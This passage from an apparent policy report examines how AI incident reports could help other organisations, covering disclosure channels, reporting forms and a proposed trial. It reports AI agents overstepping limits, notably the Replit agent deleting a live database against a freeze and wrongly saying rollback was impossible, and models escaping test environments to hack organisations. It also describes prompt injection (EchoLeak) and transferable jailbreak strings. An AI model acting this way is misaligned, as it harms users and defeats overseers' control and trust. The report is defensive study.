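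MITRE also has ATLAS, an AI version of its catalogue of attack techniques. In October 2024 it added an exchange through which organisations can submit AI incidents and receive anonymised accounts of incidents at other organisations. Anonymity should make companies more willing to contribute, but it may also remove the details another company needs to judge whether its own system is similar. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the exchange has led anyone to change a product.

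The largest AI developers also have a private channel. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's public disclosure, which also reached Wikimedia. Wikimedia is not an AI developer and might not have received the information through a private channel like the Forum's.

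A government centre has been slower to appear. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) was still arguing for an "AI threat fusion center". In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information as an area for future work, which suggests that no such centre was yet in routine use. CISA, the obvious part of the department to run one, has had no permanent head since January 2025. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA is also missing from that task force.

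Senator Ed Markey has proposed an investigative board that follows Knake, Shostack and Wheeler's advice fairly closely. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, explains that the board could subpoena witnesses, would not assign legal fault, and would examine near misses. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It might therefore not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, although other companies have learned more from that incident than from any other AI incident so far.

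### Whether anyone can patch a model

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, telling the manufacturer privately and publishing once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. This is harder to organise in AI, because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in several others. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that such shared flaws are common enough to need their own system. They propose a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect.

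The proposal addresses the hardest part of the first two steps of transfer, since companies wouldn't have to find the report or recognise that it was relevant. It is less certain what they could then do about it. Kornilova and colleagues' argument that most AI harms have no flaw "at rest" applies here. A more practical objection is that a developer may change a hosted model without changing its name, and the same model may behave differently with different instructions or tools. Retraining a model to stop one kind of behaviour may also not stop close variants of it.

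*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues, supports the objection. It describes strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely available models and often worked on commercial ones too. The companies could block the published strings, but not every other string of the same kind. The attack usually succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. A coordinator would have been right to warn both companies, but should not have assumed that they had the same problem.

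In other cases, one discovery did lead several companies to act. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) showed that outsiders could recover part of a hidden model through the interface customers use. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Neither had to retrain a model, because the weakness lay in how much information the service gave out.

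Late in 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk described more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools from many vendors, under the name *IDEsaster*. The flaws led to 24 CVE identifiers. Most of the tools had added an AI agent to an existing code editor, whose older features had been reasonably safe while only people used them. Several vendors fixed their products, and at least one warned users instead. This is close to an ideal case of transfer, since a vendor not on Marzouk's list could still check which of its own older features an agent can now reach. It also fits Leveson's point that a component can be safe in one system and dangerous in another.

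So the objection is strong for a model's learned behaviour and much weaker for the software around the model. The Replit deletion was mostly a software problem, because separate databases would have prevented it whatever the agent did. Mythos 5's attack on an outside project involved both. Nobody can patch the model's recklessness, but another laboratory can check in minutes whether an internet connection is closed, just as it can check a version number.

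Checking a repair to a model's behaviour takes much more work. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of attempts and its developer announces a fix. A customer who sees no failure in 100 attempts has little evidence that the fix worked, because an unchanged model would pass the same test 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). The customer would need about 300 attempts without a failure to bring that figure below 5 per cent, and would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

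Hosted products have one large advantage over the websites of 2014. The data leak that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot received a CVE identifier, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so no customer was left running a vulnerable version. But customers had no version number to check and had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that the fix had worked.

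## What a report needs for use in another setting

An administrator needed little more than a version number to act on the Heartbleed warning. Most AI incidents have no equivalent identifier, so a reader who runs a different system needs to know what the original system was for, what it had permission to do, who was supervising it, and which safeguards failed. Some proposals would put this information on a standard form, while others would change who investigates an incident and who receives the findings.

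Better report forms mainly help with the second and third steps of transfer, which are recognising that a report is relevant and judging whether its causal claim holds elsewhere. They cannot help if nobody reports the incident or acts on the lesson.

### What the proposed forms ask for

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, under headings that include harm, economic context, the AI model, and the system's task and output. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for use across countries and sectors.

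*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares how health care, transport and cybersecurity report incidents. Health care's voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, so Dixon and Frase recommended a standard set of fields for AI that particular sectors could add to. Their 2025 follow-up for CSET, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, has five components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context.

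The EU has focused on the causes of incidents. In a draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), it asks developers for the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. The EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis or what evidence to use, so the paper proposes a framework for AI agents.

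The table shows where the four kinds of context would fit, judging the OECD and CSET proposals by their main headings.

| Proposal | Intended use | Permissions | Human oversight | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD criteria | Task and output | No obvious place | No obvious place | No obvious place |
| CSET components | Context | Technical data | Context | Technical data |
| EU draft code | Only if it was a cause | Only if they were a cause | Only if it was a cause | Only if they were a cause |
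| Ezell and colleagues | The task and the user's prompts | Tools, the actions they allow, and credentials | No category | Logs from filters and other guardrails |

Ezell and colleagues' framework is the most useful on permissions, a gap in the Agent Incident Registry, but it is weak on oversight. The aviation investigation method it borrows from covers poor supervision and organisational pressures as well as individual errors, but the framework's list of causes has no category for the people supervising an agent. An investigator who followed it closely would record that the medical scribe had invented a patient's drug use, but might never ask why the doctor signed the note.

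A root cause analysis can also leave out context because it never changes. If staff watch every run of a coding agent, nobody will list that monitoring as a cause of a failure, even though another company would need to know the agent was being watched.

### Separating the causes of an agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are choices the developers made before anyone used the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.
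- Contextual factors are conditions in the particular case, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access, or a web page containing an attacker's instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The label describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

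This sorting gives a reader some idea of who else might be at risk. System factors stay the same across uses, so a fault in the scaffolding matters to every customer who uses that product. A contextual factor matters to anyone working under similar conditions, including people who use a competitor's product.

Different causes of an incident can be hard to tell apart from outside. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a customer support agent usually gives good personalized advice but sometimes gives generic advice, because a limit on requests stops it from reading the customer's order history. A company that saw only the generic advice might retrain the model, which wouldn't help. The order system's error log would quickly show the real cause.

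Even full access to the records doesn't guarantee that a company can identify the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had all the records, but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

Much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators:

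| | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it |
| System | Exact model and system version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training details and a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | What each tool allowed the agent to do | What the agent did with each tool, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

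After a severe incident, investigators might also need secure access to the same version of the model to replay the event. AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack depended on a detailed record to restart from.

How long companies keep their logs may matter as much as what the logs contain. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If nobody noticed an agent's harmful action for two months, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a company with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those with access to somebody's bank account.

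### The Replit deletion as a record

The table below describes the Replit deletion under these headings and adds rows for oversight, recovery and exposure. The last column gives a judgement about what a hospital or bank could learn from each row.

| Field | What public accounts establish | What they don't establish | Use to a hospital or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Building and changing software for a customer | How much work on live data Replit expected | Relevant if its own agent can change live records |
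| System | Replit's coding agent | Exact model version, settings and scaffolding | Very little |
| Instructions | Make no changes during the freeze, and show proposed changes first | Whether the model still had these instructions in its context when it deleted the data | Don't rely on instructions to stop a payment or an edit to a patient's file |
| Permissions | The agent could delete live data without approval | Whose credentials it used and what else it could reach | List every action its own agent can take that is hard to undo |
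| Oversight | Lemkin was directing the agent | Whether anyone was watching at the moment of deletion | None without that fact |
| Failed safeguards | The instructions failed, and no barrier kept the agent from live data | Whether Replit had another check that also failed | Put a barrier in front of each action on the list |
| Agent's error | It acted against its instructions | Whether it overlooked, misread or overrode them | None without the logs |
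| Harm and recovery | It deleted a live database, and Lemkin recovered the data although the agent's output had ruled out a rollback | Why that output was wrong | Practise restoring data without the agent's help |
| Changes afterwards | Separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode | Whether deletions became rarer | Let the agent prepare drafts for a person to release |
| Exposure | Nothing | How many other runs had the same access | No basis for estimating a rate |

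The missing logs matter only for some remedies. If the instructions had dropped out of the text the model was working from, repeating them might have saved the data. If they were still in that text and the model acted against them, repeating them would probably have done nothing. A permission that blocked the deletion would have worked in either case. A bank can therefore act on the permissions row now, but it can't learn from this record how to word its own agent's instructions.

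Most of the useful entries in the last column are in the rows on instructions, permissions, failed safeguards, recovery and later changes. The exact model version is almost useless to a hospital or bank, though it would matter a great deal to another Replit customer. One short form covering those five topics could serve readers in very different settings reasonably well, provided investigators could get the remaining details.

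Ezell and colleagues' worked example, EchoLeak, has a similar gap. This flaw let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public advisories show that the software filtered out neither the malicious email nor the harmful output, but not whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and complied. Another company knows enough to test its own assistant with such an email, but can't tell whether Microsoft's repair would suit that assistant.

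### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank, made seven recommendations in September 2026, mostly about what should happen before and after someone fills in a form. The table matches these recommendations to steps of transfer and to precedents. This matching was done for this section, not by GovAI.

| Recommendation | Step it would mainly repair | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | A report exists | The FDA's malfunction rule; aviation's voluntary ASRS |
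| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | A report exists | Voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Investigate serious cases independently | The causal claim holds | The NTSB; METR's six days at OpenAI |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to agents | A report exists | None in the evidence above |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The causal claim holds | Flight recorders |
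| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | A report exists | ASRS |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Someone makes a change | FAA directives |

Under these proposals, authorities would receive near-miss reports, investigators would have access to preserved data, and the rest of the industry would receive the lessons. Sharing lessons this way would be new even in Europe. GovAI notes that EU law doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely with one another, or require an independent outside investigation.

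The seventh recommendation has the best support from other industries, because freight railways learned from one another's accidents largely through outside agencies. It also addresses the step that most proposals neglect. The case for independent investigation is fairly good, but AI's one prominent example was small and voluntary, and GovAI says the limited scope of such investigations left important questions open. Attribution has the least support. It should help, because neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins, but nobody has shown that victims would report more if they could identify the agent.

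### The October 2026 practices

The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA follow an incident from preparation to publication:

| Stage | Practices | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and procedures ready | Outside auditors and evaluators |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Mainly the company itself |
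| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Mainly the company itself |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Mainly the company itself |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly | Victims, the three agencies and the public |

Preparation includes giving outsiders a way to report incidents to the company. Wikimedia, for example, could have used one to tell OpenAI about edits made by OpenAI's agents.

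Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies' technical advice is at a middle level of generality, which tends to transfer well. They recommend that companies give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and state the task's limits clearly. An engineer can apply this advice without having read about the Hugging Face incident, so the agencies have already done much of the work of identifying what is relevant.

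Following the guidance may be harder. According to Johnson, it cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this because there was too much data for people to read.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say some may also apply to those that deploy them. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the Replit deletion would probably qualify and EchoLeak would not, even though tighter permissions would help with both. A company that followed the definition strictly could file reports of the same weakness in two separate places.

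NIST also held a workshop on incident management in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, with more than 400 participants. The workshop report, published in November, covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It leaves evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users for future work. That division makes any reporting form hard to complete. If a clinic's scribe fails, no one party could complete the record alone, because the model's developer knows how it trained the model, the scribe's vendor has the logs, and the clinic knows who was supposed to check the note.

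NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which people often combine. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) makes the related argument that rules for reporting cyber incidents should follow from the policy purposes they serve. A regulator deciding whether a company broke the law needs names and dates, but an engineer applying the lessons in another setting can usually do without the names and needs to know what permissions the AI system had.

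### Objections to fuller reports

Complete logs take up storage, and investigations take up engineers' time. Overlapping rules add more work. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A common form would reduce the duplication. Companies can also limit storage by keeping full logs for a short period, and longer only for serious cases or risky uses. These measures help a small clinic less, because it may have to pay its vendor for both storage and investigations.

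An agent's logs may contain confidential information, such as patients' records or a customer's trade secrets. Redacting the logs and giving investigators secure access solves part of this problem. But Ezell and colleagues concede that a regulator with exclusive access may lack the expertise to analyse what it receives, and that outsiders then can't check its conclusions. They suggest publishing some of the data or regular summaries of trends. Summaries would protect patients well but remove much of the context that another hospital needs.

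A company's lawyers have good reason to fear that a document listing each safeguard that failed will be used against it in lawsuits. Hoefer argues that the same document could give evaluators real behaviour to test for and help insurers learn which controls reduce risk. The usual proposal is a legal safe harbour for such reports, but a broad one could leave an injured patient without evidence. Lawmakers could copy aviation's compromise, which keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages lawsuits but lets lawyers use its factual findings.

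The objection that incident reports help attackers is strong for an unfixed flaw, and coordinated disclosure is the established answer. The objection is much weaker once a fix exists. A useful warning about EchoLeak has to explain that an office assistant may obey instructions hidden in an email, but it can leave out the email itself. After an accident such as the Replit deletion, an attacker would gain little from learning that the agent had too much access if the company had already removed that access.

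**People leave long forms half empty.** The FDA's form has a field for the location of an event, for example, but none of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined included it. Mascellino reports that CISA has nevertheless made its voluntary form longer. Dixon and Frase suggest collecting some data automatically, and software could easily fill in the agent's version, tools and permissions. A person would still have to write down who was supervising the agent and what the supervisor looked at, because logs of the agent's commands don't contain this. This is probably the easiest of the five objections to address through design, by requiring a short first report and a longer one only for cases that somebody decides to investigate.

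### What people have tried so far

Most of the proposals rest on argument or on other industries' experience. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory system by comparing advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. These comparisons are a reasonable way to choose a design, but they assume that lessons about reporting itself transfer between sectors.

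There have been a few trials of information sharing in AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes an exercise in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. Such an exercise can show whether people know whom to contact, but not whether contacting them prevents later incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement also covers worrying new capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so outsiders can't judge whether it works.

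*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers could revise their safety practices in response to information from one another. Anthropic did so two years later, after OpenAI's disclosure. But that case involved a long public account of a spectacular failure and had no comparison group. Nobody has tested whether a form with fields for permissions and oversight leads to safer products than an ordinary news story.

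### A trial that researchers could run

Researchers could avoid the huge trial that waiting for real harm would require by testing the finished systems in simulation. They would recruit teams that were about to build AI agents for different purposes, such as paying invoices, updating patients' records or maintaining software, and assign each team at random to one of three groups:

1. Teams that receive a matched incident, such as the Replit deletion, with the context fields filled in and the lesson about permissions.
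2. Teams that receive the same advice about permissions with no incident attached.
3. Teams that receive a general safety guide of about the same length.

When the agents were ready, testers who didn't know which group each team was in would give every agent the same kinds of problems. They might interrupt a half-finished update or assign a task the agent couldn't complete within its limits, then see whether it did something irreversible. They would also check that the agent could still do its ordinary work, since an agent with no permissions would pass every safety test.

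Suppose 60 per cent of the agents fail in the group with the general guide and 30 per cent fail in the group with matched incidents. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group, or 126 altogether. Testing whether the incident itself adds anything to the plain advice would require more teams, about 160 in each group if the plain advice reduced failures to 45 per cent and matched incidents reduced them to 30 per cent.

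A large company with hundreds of internal teams could manage this, or several companies could share the work through a body such as AISI. Because teams talk to one another, randomising whole departments would be safer, but it would require even more teams. The company could give every team the lesson after the test and before its agent went into use, so the trial would not leave any customer with a less safe product.

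Splitting the results by type of agent would measure transfer directly. If the Replit record helped the teams maintaining software but not the teams paying invoices, the lesson would have transferred only to the most similar work. The researchers could then rewrite the record to describe the permissions first and the databases last, and try it on new teams. They could also test the original teams again six months later, when they had started other projects, to see whether anyone still used the lesson without a reminder.
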